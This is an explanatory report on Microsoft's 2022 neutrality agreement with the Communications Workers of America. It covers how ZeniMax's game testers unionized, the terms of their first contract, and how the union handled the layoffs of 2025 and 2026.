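# Microsoft's 2022 neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America and the ZeniMax Workers United union

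## What Microsoft promised in June 2022, and why

In June 2022 Microsoft signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US trade union, promising not to campaign against the union while workers decided whether to join. The agreement concerned workers at Activision Blizzard, the video game company behind Call of Duty and World of Warcraft, which Microsoft was trying to buy for $68.7 billion. Regulators were still reviewing the purchase. Game testers at ZeniMax Media, which Microsoft already owned, formed a union, ZeniMax Workers United, under a similar arrangement in January 2023 and ratified a first contract in June 2025.

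CWA represents workers in telecommunications, media, airlines, health care and public service, and more recently in technology and games. ZeniMax, based in Rockville, Maryland, owns the publisher of The Elder Scrolls, Fallout and Doom. Microsoft bought ZeniMax in 2021 for $7.5 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Microsoft just got its first ever labor union in the U.S.* (O'Brien, 2023). ZeniMax's testers, or quality assurance (QA) workers, find and report faults in games before and after release.

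### How US workers usually form a union

Private-sector workers in the US usually form a union through the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections and hears charges of unlawful conduct. Supporters collect signed cards from their colleagues. Once 30 percent of the proposed bargaining unit (the jobs that one union contract will cover) have signed, the union can ask the NLRB for an election. The agency settles any dispute about who belongs in the unit and holds a secret ballot. The union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast. The employer must then bargain with it in good faith, though the law does not force either side to agree to anything.

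Before the vote, the employer can tell workers in letters, meetings and conversations with their supervisors that a union would be bad for them, and it can hire consultants to help. It can also contest which workers belong in the unit, and that takes time. The law bars it from threatening or dismissing union supporters, or promising benefits to people who vote no, but a charge about such conduct can take months or years to resolve, often until long after the vote.

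In May 2022, testers at Raven Software, an Activision studio in Wisconsin, voted to join CWA. They had gone on strike and started a union drive after the studio laid off a dozen of them in December 2021, according to Labor Notes' *Video Game Workers Win First Contract at Microsoft-Owned Blizzard* (2026). Activision had repeatedly tried to delay the election, according to *CWA and Microsoft Announce Historic Labor Neutrality Agreement*, a report from NABET-CWA, the union's broadcasting division.

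An employer that signs a neutrality agreement gives up its right to run such a campaign. The promise covers only the employer's conduct while workers are deciding whether to unionize. Recognition comes later, when the employer accepts the union as the workers' bargaining representative and must begin to bargain with it. Card check measures support by counting signed cards, without an NLRB election. It is separate from neutrality, so an employer can accept a card count and still campaign against the union, or stay silent and insist on an election.

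Workers who form a union must still negotiate a contract that sets pay and conditions, and a neutral employer has not promised to accept any particular terms. Neutrality agreements typically don't cover contract negotiations, as the games news site Aftermath noted in October 2025. By then, only two of the many unions at Microsoft's game studios had finished bargaining a first contract, and each took years.

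### The five provisions

Microsoft (2022) and CWA set out five provisions in a joint press release on 13 June 2022:

1. Microsoft would take "a neutral approach" when employees showed interest in joining a union. The release does not define the phrase. CWA's president at the time, Chris Shelton, told a meeting of the union's officers that Microsoft would remain "absolutely neutral". Neutrality is not support, and Microsoft did not undertake to recommend the union to anyone.

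2. Employees could easily talk to one another and to union representatives about membership, in a way that avoided disrupting the business. US law already protects workers who discuss a union during their breaks, but it generally lets an employer keep outside organizers off its property. Shelton said that CWA organizers would have access to the workplace, which is more than the law requires.

3. Employees would have a streamlined process, with some technical support, for choosing whether to join. In practice this meant an online portal alongside the usual cards.

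4. Employees could keep their choice confidential. This answers a common objection to card counts, which is that organizers can see who has not signed and put pressure on them.

5. If Microsoft and CWA disagreed about the agreement, they would try to settle the matter promptly. If they failed, they would go to expedited arbitration, in which a private third party decides the dispute. Speed matters to a union because an organizing drive can collapse while a charge waits at the NLRB.

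In an account published by NABET-CWA, Shelton said that each worker would either sign a card or vote in a confidential ballot, and that a neutral third party would oversee the count instead of the NLRB. The parties used this method at Activision in March 2024. According to CWA's *Quality Assurance Workers at Activision Establish Largest Certified Union in the U.S.*, a neutral arbitrator confirmed that a majority of workers had either signed a card or chosen representation through the portal.

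This is a harder test than an NLRB election in one respect. The union needs a majority of everyone in the unit, so a worker who does not respond in effect counts as a no, rather than being left out of the count as in an NLRB election. The process is easier for the union in other ways, because it faces no opposing campaign and no hearings over procedure.

The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public. Microsoft's blog post announcing it referred readers to the joint release for details. Outsiders therefore cannot check what managers may say to staff about the union, or what an arbitrator can order if a manager breaks the rules. The release gives a start date but no end date, which became important later.

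### What CWA gave in return

CWA had objected to the Activision Blizzard purchase before June 2022. In the joint release, Shelton said that the agreement addressed the union's earlier concerns about the purchase, which he did not list, and that "as a result, we support its approval". He also said the agreement would ensure that the purchase benefited Activision Blizzard's workers and "the broader video game labor market". Labor Notes describes the deal as a straightforward exchange of neutrality for support.

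Regulators under President Joe Biden were paying more attention to how mergers affect workers. Regulators had traditionally focused on whether customers would pay more. But a merger also reduces the number of employers competing for the same staff. Activision might once have had to raise a tester's pay to keep them from leaving for Microsoft, but it would have less need to once Microsoft owned it. Economists call an employer's power to hold down pay in this way monopsony power. A union can counter it, because workers who bargain together depend less on a rival's job offer to raise their pay. By this reasoning, an agreement that makes unions easier to form could offset some of the harm of a merger.

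The weak point in the argument is that the benefit depends on workers forming unions and then winning contracts good enough to make up for the lost competition. Microsoft had promised only not to obstruct unionization.

O'Brien reported that Microsoft's pledge was meant to appeal to these concerns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that review mergers, still sued in December 2022 to block the purchase. Its case was based on competition in game consoles, subscriptions and cloud gaming, which a promise to workers could not address. In July 2023 a federal judge refused to halt the deal, and Microsoft completed it on 13 October 2023. CWA's support meant that the union would not oppose the deal, but there is no sign that it changed the outcome of the review.

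In the union's view, the agreement gained force when the Microsoft/Activision merger closed. CWA wrote in *Completion of Microsoft/Activision Merger Will Transform the Video Game and Technology Labor Market* that almost 10,000 workers had a clear path to collective bargaining.

### Principle or self-interest

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out four general principles about unions on the company's blog on 2 June 2022, eleven days before Microsoft signed with CWA. The company would listen to employees' concerns. It would respect their legal right to form or join a union, and it saw no benefit in resisting lawful efforts to do so. It would work with unions on ways to make that choice "simpler, rather than more difficult", including private agreements. And it would keep a close relationship with all its employees, including those with a union.

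Smith gave two reasons. Union campaigns were spreading across the country, and he expected them to reach more businesses, possibly including Microsoft. The company also had decades of experience with unions abroad and with works councils in Europe, which are elected bodies that represent a company's employees.

Reporters linked the principles to Microsoft's pending purchase of Activision. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Says It Will Work With Unions, With Eye on Activision* (2022) called them "a pre-emptive stance". McKay (2022), writing for the trade site IT Brew, sarcastically introduced them as the promise of a company "attempting to win regulatory approval". Engadget's *Little of Microsoft's 'principles for employee organizing' is actually pro-union* found little substance in them, and began with Smith's statement that employees "will never need to organize" to have a dialogue with the company's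 leaders.

Engadget's criticism was fair at the time. The principles are a statement of policy, and a worker who thinks Microsoft has broken them cannot take the complaint to an arbitrator. The agreement with CWA provided for arbitration, but only at Activision Blizzard and only if Microsoft's purchase of the company went through.

Microsoft's later conduct is better evidence of its motives than its statements in June 2022. In December 2022, testers at ZeniMax announced that they were organizing. The Activision Blizzard agreement did not cover them, but Microsoft accepted a similar process, and CWA credits it with acting on its principles. However, the Activision Blizzard purchase was still under review, and the FTC sued to block it that same month, so a public fight with CWA would have been damaging. Principle and self-interest would both have led Microsoft to accept the process.

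The merger is a weaker explanation for the May 2024 extension, in which Microsoft agreed to neutrality for all eligible ZeniMax staff. The Activision Blizzard purchase had closed seven months earlier, and although the FTC was still appealing the court's ruling, CWA's support mattered much less than it had in 2022. According to CWA, Microsoft had by then also included a neutrality framework in an AI partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions. However, the Activision Blizzard agreement later expired with no announced successor, which is some evidence that the merger was a motive.

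The merger probably explains why Microsoft accepted a binding contract in June 2022 and not just a set of principles. It explains the 2024 extension much less well. By then Microsoft had seen several hundred testers organize without much trouble, and may have decided that neutrality did it little harm.

### Three agreements and their dates

Microsoft's promises to CWA were three separate agreements, though news reports often treat them as one that grew over time. Game Developer (2024), for example, reported in May 2024 that the Activision Blizzard agreement now included ZeniMax Workers United. But the testers in that union already had recognition, and the new promise was for their colleagues who had not yet organized. CWA's own announcement also used the word "extended", but CWA then described the new agreement as "similar to" the ones for Activision Blizzard and ZeniMax testers.

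| Agreement | Workers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Activision Blizzard employees | From 60 days after the purchase closed until October 2025 |
| December 2022 | ZeniMax testers | Used for the vote that ended in January 2023 |
| May 2024 | All eligible ZeniMax employees | Until May 2026, according to a union organizer |

CWA has given two different start dates for the Activision Blizzard agreement. The joint release of June 2022 set the start at 60 days after the purchase closed, and CWA repeated this at closing, which puts the start at 12 December 2023. But in its May 2024 announcement, CWA wrote that the agreement "went into effect in April of this year".

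The December date is more likely to be right. About 600 Activision testers won recognition through the card-and-portal process in March 2024, before the supposed April start. This alone does not settle the question, since Microsoft had already let the ZeniMax testers use a similar process without being bound to. But the end date also supports December. The agreement expired on 13 October 2025, exactly two years after the purchase closed, which suggests that the parties counted its term from the closing. By "April", CWA may have meant some later administrative step, or it may have made a mistake.

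### How many workers joined

The March 2024 vote brought the number of union workers at Microsoft to about 1,000, according to The Star's *Microsoft game testers boost union ranks at company to 1,000* (2024). Nearly all of them were testers. Developers soon followed, although The Star's report had suggested that better-paid staff might be harder to organize. In July 2024, 500 people who make World of Warcraft formed a "wall-to-wall" unit, which covers every kind of job on a team, from artists to engineers. Another 200 developers on Overwatch, 160 people in Blizzard's story and franchise team and 450 on Diablo unionized in 2025.

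By December 2025 Microsoft had more than 3,600 union-represented workers, according to CWA's *Video Game Developers in Texas Vote to Form Latest Wall-to-Wall Union* (2025). In September 2026 Labor Notes reported that CWA had organized 4,000 Microsoft game workers. That total includes a few small groups, such as the Raven testers, that organized through the NLRB before any neutrality agreement took effect.

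It is also the number of people who have organized since 2022, not the number who work at Microsoft under a union today. There were nearly 600 Activision testers when they joined. CWA reported that their first contract covered just over 260 when they ratified it in December 2026. Layoffs have reduced other units too. CWA told the NLRB in 2026 that Microsoft had cut more than 400 unionized workers without negotiating, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*.

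The growth had other causes besides neutrality. Chris Hays, a programmer at ZeniMax's Doom studio, id Software, said in Aftermath's *Doom Studio id Software Unionizes To Secure AI Protections, Benefits* that the big push there came from layoffs and studio closures at Microsoft in 2024. Neutrality made it less risky to support a union openly at work. Carol Blean, a test analyst on Blizzard's card game Hearthstone, told Aftermath that workers usually have to be "very secretive" about organizing, but that her team could discuss it openly.

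### The expiry, and what remains

The clearest evidence that workers valued the agreement is that nearly 500 Blizzard employees voted to join CWA around its deadline in October 2025. About 100 worked on Hearthstone and a related game. Nearly 400 others worked on Battle.net, Blizzard's online platform, and formed two units, one of roughly 300 engineers, designers and managers, and one of around 80 people in translation, testing and customer support. The platform staff "squeezed in their vote" before the agreement ended, according to Aftermath's *Battle.net Workers Unionize As Microsoft Neutrality Agreement Expires*.

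The Hearthstone team had started its own push to unionize about three months earlier. Dominic Calkosz, a senior game designer, told Aftermath that learning of the deadline had been "a wake up call", because forming a union might become much harder afterwards. The expiry left the unions Microsoft had already recognized in place, but removed the protection for Activision Blizzard workers who had not yet organized. Those workers can still use the NLRB process, and Microsoft's four principles have no end date, but the workers can no longer take neutrality complaints to the arbitrator provided for in the 2022 agreement.

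Workers at id Software faced a later deadline. In December 2025, 165 of the studio's roughly 185 employees formed a union, and Hays said the separate ZeniMax agreement was valid until May 2026. He and his colleagues had kept that date in mind when they judged whether they had enough support. A May 2026 expiry would again mean a two-year term. It is unclear whether Microsoft and CWA then renewed the ZeniMax agreement.

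When Microsoft recognized the id Software union, CWA attributed this to the company's "stated labor principles" and did not mention the neutrality agreement, although by Hays's account it was still in force. CWA had used the same phrase about two other ZeniMax groups in mid-2025, in *Video Game Developers and Customer Service Workers at Microsoft Form New Unions*. So if Microsoft recognizes another union on the basis of its principles, that will not show whether a binding agreement is still in force.

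The ZeniMax testers have independent protection in their own contract, ZeniMax Media and CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025). Article 5, Section 4 requires the company to stay neutral towards the union. The company "shall not discourage support for, or participation in the Union", or present the union to employees as a bad thing. The contract runs from 19 June 2025 to 30 April 2028.

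This clause protects the testers' existing union, whereas the agreements with Microsoft were meant to help workers form new ones. A recognized union can still lose support, because members can leave, new hires may never join, and workers can petition the NLRB for a vote to remove it. The clause bars ZeniMax from encouraging any of this among the testers. It gives no comparable protection to staff at other Microsoft studios who have not yet organized.

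## How the ZeniMax testers formed a union and won a first contract

About 300 game testers at ZeniMax organized in late 2022, and Microsoft recognized their union on 3 January 2023. The testers worked in Rockville and Hunt Valley, Maryland, and in Austin and Dallas, Texas, for studios that included Bethesda Game Studios, id Software, Arkane Austin and ZeniMax Online Studios. They won their first contract almost two and a half years after Microsoft recognized the union.

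### Why the testers organized

Wayne Dayberry, a senior tester in Rockville, told O'Brien that the campaign began before Microsoft bought ZeniMax in 2021. It started later in Texas. Dylan Burton, a senior tester at id Software, said in Windows Central's *A unionized gaming industry?* that people there had long treated the idea of a union as "kind of a joke". A few colleagues began to discuss it seriously in June or July 2022 and later contacted the Maryland studios. The campaign was already under way when Microsoft signed its agreement with CWA in June 2022, but the agreement probably helped it spread.

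Burton named pay as one of the biggest reasons for unionizing. Wages had not kept up with the cost of living, and many testers shared apartments with several roommates. Dayberry said that game companies treat testers as "replaceable cogs". Testers also complained of crunch, the industry's word for long stretches of overtime, often before a release. ZeniMax had recently made overtime voluntary, but many employees still felt pressure to accept it, according to PC Gamer's *Bethesda QA workers are forming a union of their own*. Testing offered few routes to a better job, and Burton said experienced people left because it felt like a dead end.

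### The vote and recognition

Testers began signing union cards in November 2022. From 2 to 31 December, they could instead show their support through a confidential online portal, according to CODE-CWA's *Quality Assurance Workers at Microsoft’s ZeniMax Studios Establish Company’s First Union* (2023), a release from CWA's campaign to organize technology and game workers. The unit covered all of ZeniMax's QA employees in the US. On 3 January 2023, CWA announced that a "supermajority" had chosen the union, though it did not publish the count. A neutral third party confirmed the majority, and Microsoft recognized the union the same day.

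The testers who spoke publicly about management's conduct had no complaints. Burton asked managers and human resources staff whether particular organizing steps, such as sending an email, were allowed, and found them at least neutral and usually encouraging. Dayberry told O'Brien there had been no retaliation or "union-busting". According to a newsletter from CODE-CWA (2023), Microsoft held no captive audience meetings, which are compulsory meetings where an employer argues against a union. In the same newsletter, Autumn Mitchell, another tester, called the company's neutrality "nothing short of an absolute gift".

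These accounts all come from union supporters, who gave them while CWA wanted regulators to approve Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. But Burton and Mitchell later criticized Microsoft sharply over the contract talks, which makes their praise for its conduct during the vote more believable.

### Why neutrality did not speed up the contract

When Microsoft recognized the union, it said it looked forward to "good faith negotiations". US law already required these. Both sides must meet at reasonable times and honestly try to agree on pay, hours and working conditions, though they are not required to reach a deal. If an employer bargains in bad faith, the NLRB can order it to resume negotiating, but the Supreme Court ruled in *H.K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970) that the agency cannot impose contract terms.

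Some neutrality agreements let an arbitrator set the terms of a first contract if talks stall. None of the five provisions that Microsoft and CWA published in June 2022 did this, so once the testers had their union, they had to rely on the usual means of persuading an employer, including publicity and strikes.

During the status quo period, between recognition and a first contract, the law bars an employer from changing working conditions without the union's agreement. Contract talks opened on 25 April 2023, nearly four months after recognition, and brought some improvements well before the full contract. CWA's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2025) lists a 2023 raise for contract workers from $18 to $20.75 an hour, and a 15 percent raise with back pay for testers in the Dev QA group.

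### The deal on contract workers

In December 2023 the union and Microsoft agreed that 77 temporary contract workers would join the bargaining unit. Twenty-three would get permanent full-time jobs, and the other 54 would become temporary employees of ZeniMax once the union had ratified a contract, according to CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. The two sides also reached a tentative agreement on AI that week.

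Those 54 people had to wait another 18 months. CWA had counted paid sick leave among the gains of the 2023 deal, but in April 2025 a tester, Aubrey Litchfield, said that in-house contractors still had none. Either that benefit was also delayed until the contract, or Litchfield meant contractors the deal didn't cover.

The final terms raised the remaining contractors' pay to $25 an hour, provided they passed a background check and followed the office attendance rules. That is 39 percent more than the $18 they earned before the 2023 raise. Before ratification, each was also to be offered $18,000 to leave, equal to 18 weeks' full-time pay at the new rate.

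### Remote work, outsourcing and the strike

By late 2024 the main disagreements were over remote work and outsourced testing. ZeniMax required testers to come to the office at least twice a week, and Hitmarker reported that employees complained the company had turned down many requests to work remotely. Some employees had taken their jobs during the pandemic and had never had to commute. Burton said some members would have to quit if they had to come in for even part of the week.

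The union accepted that studios use outside testers, but said Microsoft was replacing in-house work without notice or negotiation. In *Almost Three Years After Neutrality Agreement, Negotiations Between Microsoft And Unionized Workers*, Mitchell told Aftermath that some contractors had spent years on ZeniMax's teams and needed permanent jobs. Mitchell called it "quite hypocritical" that the company told them it had no room while paying for outsourced testing on the same projects.

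CWA filed an unfair labor practice charge against ZeniMax and Microsoft on 11 October 2024. The NLRB docket, *ZeniMax Media Inc. and Microsoft Corp* (2024), lists the allegation as unilateral changes, meaning that the employer changed working conditions without bargaining. The case was still open in May 2026, and the docket showed no ruling.

On 13 November 2024, hundreds of testers went on strike from 10 am to 6 pm. They picketed offices in Rockville, Hunt Valley, Austin and Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. In April 2025, members voted by more than 94 percent to authorize another strike. Testers picketed again later that month but reached a deal without a second strike.

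### Two accounts of the delay

The union blamed Microsoft for the slow talks. At the time of the November strike, one employee told reporters that the company had "continually given us their first proposal again and again" (TechSpot, 2024). In April 2025, Mitchell said in CWA's *Microsoft’s Bargaining Delays Leave Video Game Workers Without Union Contracts* (2025) that Microsoft was presenting itself as a good-faith employer but acting differently at the bargaining table.

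Microsoft gave a different account in PC Gamer's *ZeniMax workers union votes to authorize a strike against Microsoft*, saying the two sides had made "substantial progress" and had tentative agreements on most topics. The company had offered a package that included immediate raises, better benefits and three days a week in the office. By its account, the testers could already have had a contract if they had accepted.

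The two accounts are compatible. At the time of the November strike, the union itself told reporters that negotiations were "ongoing in good faith" but that it had hit "massive roadblocks" on remote work and outsourcing, according to Windows Central's *"Massive roadblocks" with Microsoft explained*. The law allows an employer to settle the easier topics and then refuse to move on the rest. Delay also hurt the testers more than Microsoft, since most of the raises and the contractors' new jobs depended on a finished contract.

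The two sides announced a tentative agreement on 30 May 2025, about two months after the strike vote. The vote may have pushed Microsoft to improve its offer, but too few details of its April package are public to compare the pay terms with those in the agreement. Microsoft got the three days of office attendance it had asked for.

Members ratified the contract by 20 June, about 26 months after talks began. It was Microsoft's first union contract in the US, according to Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025). Raven Software's testers, whose union Activision had resisted, ratified theirs soon afterwards, three years to the day after their own talks began, as NABET-CWA's *CWA Members Ratify Contract at Call of Duty Video Game Studio* reported. The two contracts came at almost the same time even though the ZeniMax talks were shorter, which suggests that the timing depended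 more on when Microsoft was ready to settle than on how each union had formed.

### Pay

The contract, CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. and Communications Workers of America* (2025), runs to April 2028. Its wage terms, in Article 30, set a minimum of $25.00 an hour for a QA tester, $27.50 for a senior tester and $33.00 for a QA lead. Newly hired temporary testers start at $23.10. Anyone paid less than the minimum for their job moved up to it after ratification. The minimums rise once, by 4 percent, on 1 January 2028.

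CWA's summary of the deal says that full-time employees' wages would rise by 13.5 percent on 1 July 2025, and PCGamesInsider.biz's *ZeniMax Workers United and Microsoft sign tentative labour agreement*, citing Bloomberg, gives the same figure. This is the largest raise, but it is not in Article 30, which provides 1.5 percent on 9 January 2026 and 3 percent each January for the rest of the term (2027 and 2028). CWA's summary dates the last raise to January 2026, a misprint for 2028.

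A full-time tester who earned $26.00 an hour at ratification, and so was already above the minimum, would see these increases:

| Date | Raise | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | $26.00 |
| July 2025 | 13.5% | $29.51 |
| January 2026 | 1.5% | $29.95 |
| January 2027 | 3% | $30.85 |
| January 2028 | 3% | $31.78 |

Full-time annual pay rises by about 22 percent in total, from roughly $54,100 to $66,100. The example leaves out promotions and merit raises. It also assumes that workers get the full January raises, although the contract lets ZeniMax prorate them based on when a worker was hired or last had a raise.

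More than half of the increase comes in the first month. The three later raises add up to less than 8 percent, so whether pay keeps up with rent, Burton's original complaint, depends on inflation through 2028. The company may add merit raises and bonuses at its sole discretion. In Maryland, testers must also pay union dues or an equivalent fee, which CWA puts at 1.3 percent of base wages. Under Texas law, only union members pay.

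New hires benefit less from the contract than existing testers do. In August 2025, ZeniMax could hire a tester at $25.00 an hour, while a colleague who had earned that same minimum in June was earning about $28.38.

### Discipline and grievances

Most US employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as they do not break a specific law, such as the ban on racial discrimination. Under the contract, ZeniMax needs just cause, meaning a fair and provable reason, to discipline or dismiss a regular employee. It must first hold an investigatory meeting, and the worker can bring a union representative. The company can still dismiss new hires without cause during their first 120 days.

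A worker who thinks the company has broken the contract can file a formal complaint, called a grievance, within 30 days. It goes to the worker's manager, then to the department head, then to the company's labor relations staff. If these steps don't resolve it, the union can try mediation or take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The three internal steps can last about 24 weeks if both sides use all the time allowed, and an arbitration hearing may come months later.

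Workers cannot file grievances over some decisions, such as annual performance reviews. The contract also promises interviews to at least five qualified testers who apply for an open job elsewhere in ZeniMax, but workers cannot file a grievance if the company breaks that promise. This weakens one of the few terms that address the testers' complaint about dead-end jobs. A separate memorandum commits the company to negotiate over new job titles and descriptions within 270 days of ratification.

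### Overtime and office days

The contract limits crunch but does not end it. ZeniMax must ask for volunteers before it assigns overtime and normally has to give seven days' notice. Nobody may work more than ten hours a day, 60 hours a week or six days in a row. After a week of more than 50 hours, the company cannot require more than 50 the next week. It could still require 60 and 50 hours in alternating weeks, an average of 55. Hourly employees earn time and a half for weekly hours above 40.

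Union members lost some of their remote work. From July 2025, testers had to be in the office three days a week, up from the two that Hitmarker had reported, and since September two of those days have been fixed as Tuesday and Wednesday. The company can require more office days for up to 90 days in any 12 months. Testers can ask for an exception, but ZeniMax decides, and they cannot challenge a refusal through a grievance or arbitration. Requests for fully remote work because of a disability are separate and still covered by federal law.

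According to CWA's summary, the union won a one-time payment of $4,200 for testers who lived at least 35 miles from every ZeniMax office by 11 February 2025 and did not already have permission to work remotely. Nine testers who lived at least 70 miles away could choose an exemption from office work instead.

### Temporary staff and game credits

ZeniMax can now employ a temporary tester for at most 12 months at a time, and for no more than two such periods in three years. This limit should prevent people from working for years without a permanent job, as Mitchell described. The company does not have to offer anyone a permanent job when the limit is reached, though, so some may lose their work sooner. Temporary testers get paid leave and health insurance, but cannot file grievances over discipline or dismissal. The contractors from the 2023 deal can file these grievances but cannot take them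 to arbitration.

Game credits give testers a public record of their work, which helps them when they apply for other jobs. ZeniMax must credit testers who worked on a game for at least 30 days before the credits were finalized and met a 90-day employment requirement before its release. Other testers appear under "Special Thanks" or a similar heading. The company must also keep a public list of corrections for cases where it cannot change the credits in the game.

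### The no-strike clause

In return for these terms, the union agreed not to strike before the contract expires on 30 April 2028, and ZeniMax agreed not to lock workers out. Such clauses are common in US union contracts. The strike ban also covers sympathy strikes and strikes over alleged unfair labor practices, although testers may refuse to cross another union's picket line. A walkout like the one in November 2024 would now break the contract. Testers who believe that ZeniMax has broken the contract or the law can still file a grievance, go to the NLRB or sue.

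## What the union could do about the layoffs of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft laid off 105 ZeniMax testers in July 2025, about two weeks after they ratified their contract. It laid off another 124 in July 2026, by the union's count. The union could not veto either round, but it could negotiate over notice, severance and the chance of getting a job back. That power came partly from US labor law and partly from the contract.

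### What an employer has to negotiate

In decision bargaining, a union and an employer negotiate over whether a change, such as a layoff, happens. In effects bargaining, the employer has already decided, and the two sides negotiate over the consequences, such as severance. Even decision bargaining does not give a union a veto, because the employer can go ahead if both sides bargain in good faith and reach an impasse, where neither will move further.

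The rules are strictest in the status quo period. An employer then generally needs the union's agreement to lay workers off, unless the contract talks as a whole have reached an impasse or the employer faces an economic emergency.

The NLRB ruled in *Lapeer Foundry* (1988) that an employer must normally bargain over a decision to lay off workers for economic reasons. But the Supreme Court had ruled in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) that an employer can close part of its business for economic reasons and bargain only over the effects on workers. A company that keeps making a game with fewer testers looks more like the employer in *Lapeer Foundry*, while one that cancels a game and lays off the team could argue that it has closed part of its business.

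The remedies differ too. If an employer unlawfully fails to bargain over the decision to lay workers off, the NLRB can order it to rehire them with back pay. If its only violation is failing to bargain over the effects of the layoffs, the usual remedy is a short period of back pay, normally at least two weeks.

A union can also give up decision bargaining in a contract, and the ZeniMax testers did.

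### The layoff terms in the testers' contract

Under Article 2 of the agreement between ZeniMax Media and CWA, the company keeps the right to lay off workers, abolish positions and use subcontractors. ZeniMax does not have to bargain over these decisions unless another article requires it. Except in an emergency, it must give the union 14 days' notice of changes that affect jobs or working conditions. If the union asks, ZeniMax must bargain over the effects of these changes before making them.

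Article 27 sets a longer notice period of 60 days for layoffs. ZeniMax must notify both the union and the affected testers, and the testers keep their base pay during that period even if the company bars them from the office.

ZeniMax also chooses which workers to lay off. Many US union contracts require employers to lay off the newest workers first, but Article 27 lets the company weigh business needs, skills, performance and length of service as it sees fit. The union therefore has little basis for challenging the choice of any particular tester.

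A laid-off tester gets one week's pay for every six months of employment, with a minimum of four weeks and a maximum of 39. ZeniMax also pays for up to six months of health insurance and 16 weeks of job-search help. The tester must sign a release of legal claims to receive this package.

The company may instead offer a voluntary separation plan. Volunteers get two weeks' pay for every six months of service, with a minimum of eight weeks and a maximum of 45, and up to nine months of health insurance. If ZeniMax turns down a tester's valid application and lays that tester off within a year, the tester still gets the plan's better terms. But the company does not have to offer a plan before it lays people off.

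Laid-off testers can stay on a recall list for a year after their last day. ZeniMax must look at the list before it considers other candidates, but it does not have to pick anyone from it. This is weaker than the usual recall right, which normally entitles a laid-off worker to an offer when a suitable job opens. A tester who comes back also starts again from zero for length of service, which reduces any later severance.

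Most of Article 27 does not apply to temporary testers. The former contractors from the 2023 deal are a partial exception, because they get severance as if ZeniMax had hired them permanently on 11 December 2023.

Under Article 29, ZeniMax may outsource testers' work, but this must not "directly result" in layoffs, fewer positions or shorter hours for union members. Because of the word "directly", if the company cut testers to save money and sent similar work to a contractor a few months later, the union would have to show that the outsourcing had caused the layoffs.

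### The July 2025 layoffs

On 2 July 2025 Microsoft announced about 9,000 layoffs. At ZeniMax, 105 testers lost their jobs, 75 of them employees and 30 contractors, according to Aubrey Litchfield, who was one of those laid off. Litchfield told Aftermath that this was a third of the QA staff (*Months After Microsoft Layoffs, Zenimax Unions Never Stopped Fighting For Impacted Workers*).

The union had no warning of the layoffs, according to a member quoted in Aftermath's *CWA ‘Deeply Disappointed’ In Microsoft, Plans To Bargain Over Layoffs*, who said ZeniMax emailed it only after the company had begun letting people go in other departments. The contract's 60-day period began with the layoff notice, so it kept testers on the payroll for longer but didn't give the union a say before the notice went out.

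Litchfield said that without the union, the testers' last day would have been 2 July. This may overstate the union's effect, because federal law already requires 60 days' notice of many large layoffs, depending on how many people lose their jobs at one site. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also promised 60 days' notice to US employees with company benefits in the January 2023 layoffs. The contract gave every regular tester a right to such notice, whatever the size of the layoff.

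The timing also reduced testers' severance. The contract bases severance for hourly staff on their wage two weeks before the announcement. That date was 18 June, before the 13.5 percent raise took effect on 1 July. A tester with five years' service who earned $26.00 an hour in June would get ten weeks' pay, or $10,400. At the July wage, it would have been about $11,800.

Testers picketed the Rockville office every week from mid-July until late August. In the effects bargaining, Microsoft conceded little on severance or rehiring for full-time testers, but the union won better severance for contractors. Before they organized, contractors had not known when their jobs would end. Litchfield said managers had told them to keep logging in until they no longer could.

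The contract also allowed the union to file grievances over how ZeniMax carried out the layoffs. In Aftermath's *With Layoffs Looming, Microsoft Unions Plan To Battle To The Bitter End*, Autumn Mitchell, the senior tester, said the union had filed some. Their outcome is not public.

CWA's broadcasting division filed an NLRB charge against ZeniMax and Microsoft in August 2025, and the charge was still open the following March. The docket, NLRB's *ZeniMax Media Inc; Microsoft Corp* (2025), lists unlawful discharge, a category that includes layoffs, and a violation of the right to a union representative in a disciplinary interview. That combination suggests a dispute over an individual dismissal rather than the mass layoff.

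### Why developers without a contract had more time

Microsoft also canceled an online game at ZeniMax Online Studios, the maker of The Elder Scrolls Online, and cut more than 200 jobs there. The studio's developers, who had a recognized union but no contract, initially kept their jobs longer than the testers did.

The testers' 60 days began on 2 July, but the developers' did not begin until mid-August, when their union and Microsoft signed a memorandum about the layoffs. The developers therefore stayed employed until October, about six weeks longer than the testers. Windows Central's *ZeniMax QA testers face whiplash and "rancid" work morale* reported in July that the developers would keep their jobs until lawyers for Microsoft and CWA had agreed on severance.

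The testers' contract already set out how a layoff would work. ZeniMax could give notice at once, and severance was fixed. The developers had not agreed to any terms and were still in the status quo period, so Microsoft risked an NLRB charge if it laid them off without a deal. Delay had mostly hurt the workers during the testers' contract talks, but now each week of it cost Microsoft another week of wages for more than 200 people.

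The developers used that position to raise the minimum severance from four weeks to eight and win 18 months of recall rights for everyone who lost a job on the canceled game. Microsoft also offered 25 people transfers to The Elder Scrolls Online, though not all accepted. Some temporary employees whom the company had sent home with pay were able to return and finish their contracts.

A no-strike clause prevented the testers from striking over the layoffs, but the developers could strike. In June 2026, Mitchell said the units without contracts had "a pretty credible strike threat".

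Trying to protect jobs without a contract is still risky. The developers' extra time depended on Microsoft being willing to bargain before the layoffs took effect. If it refused, their main legal recourse was to file a charge with the NLRB, which is a slow process.

### The July 2026 cuts

The ZeniMax unions without contracts tried to settle layoff terms before the next round. On 26 February 2026, they gave the company a proposal on layoffs and a pledge signed by more than 1,000 workers, according to CWA District 2-13 (2026), the CWA's regional body for Maryland and nearby states. The pledge called for an end to layoffs, and for advance notice, fair severance and ways to transfer to other jobs.

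Morgan Goin, a senior encounter designer at ZeniMax, told Aftermath that the company had not responded to the proposal by late June. Goin also said that bargaining time at ZeniMax Online Studios had fallen from about 12 hours a month to four.

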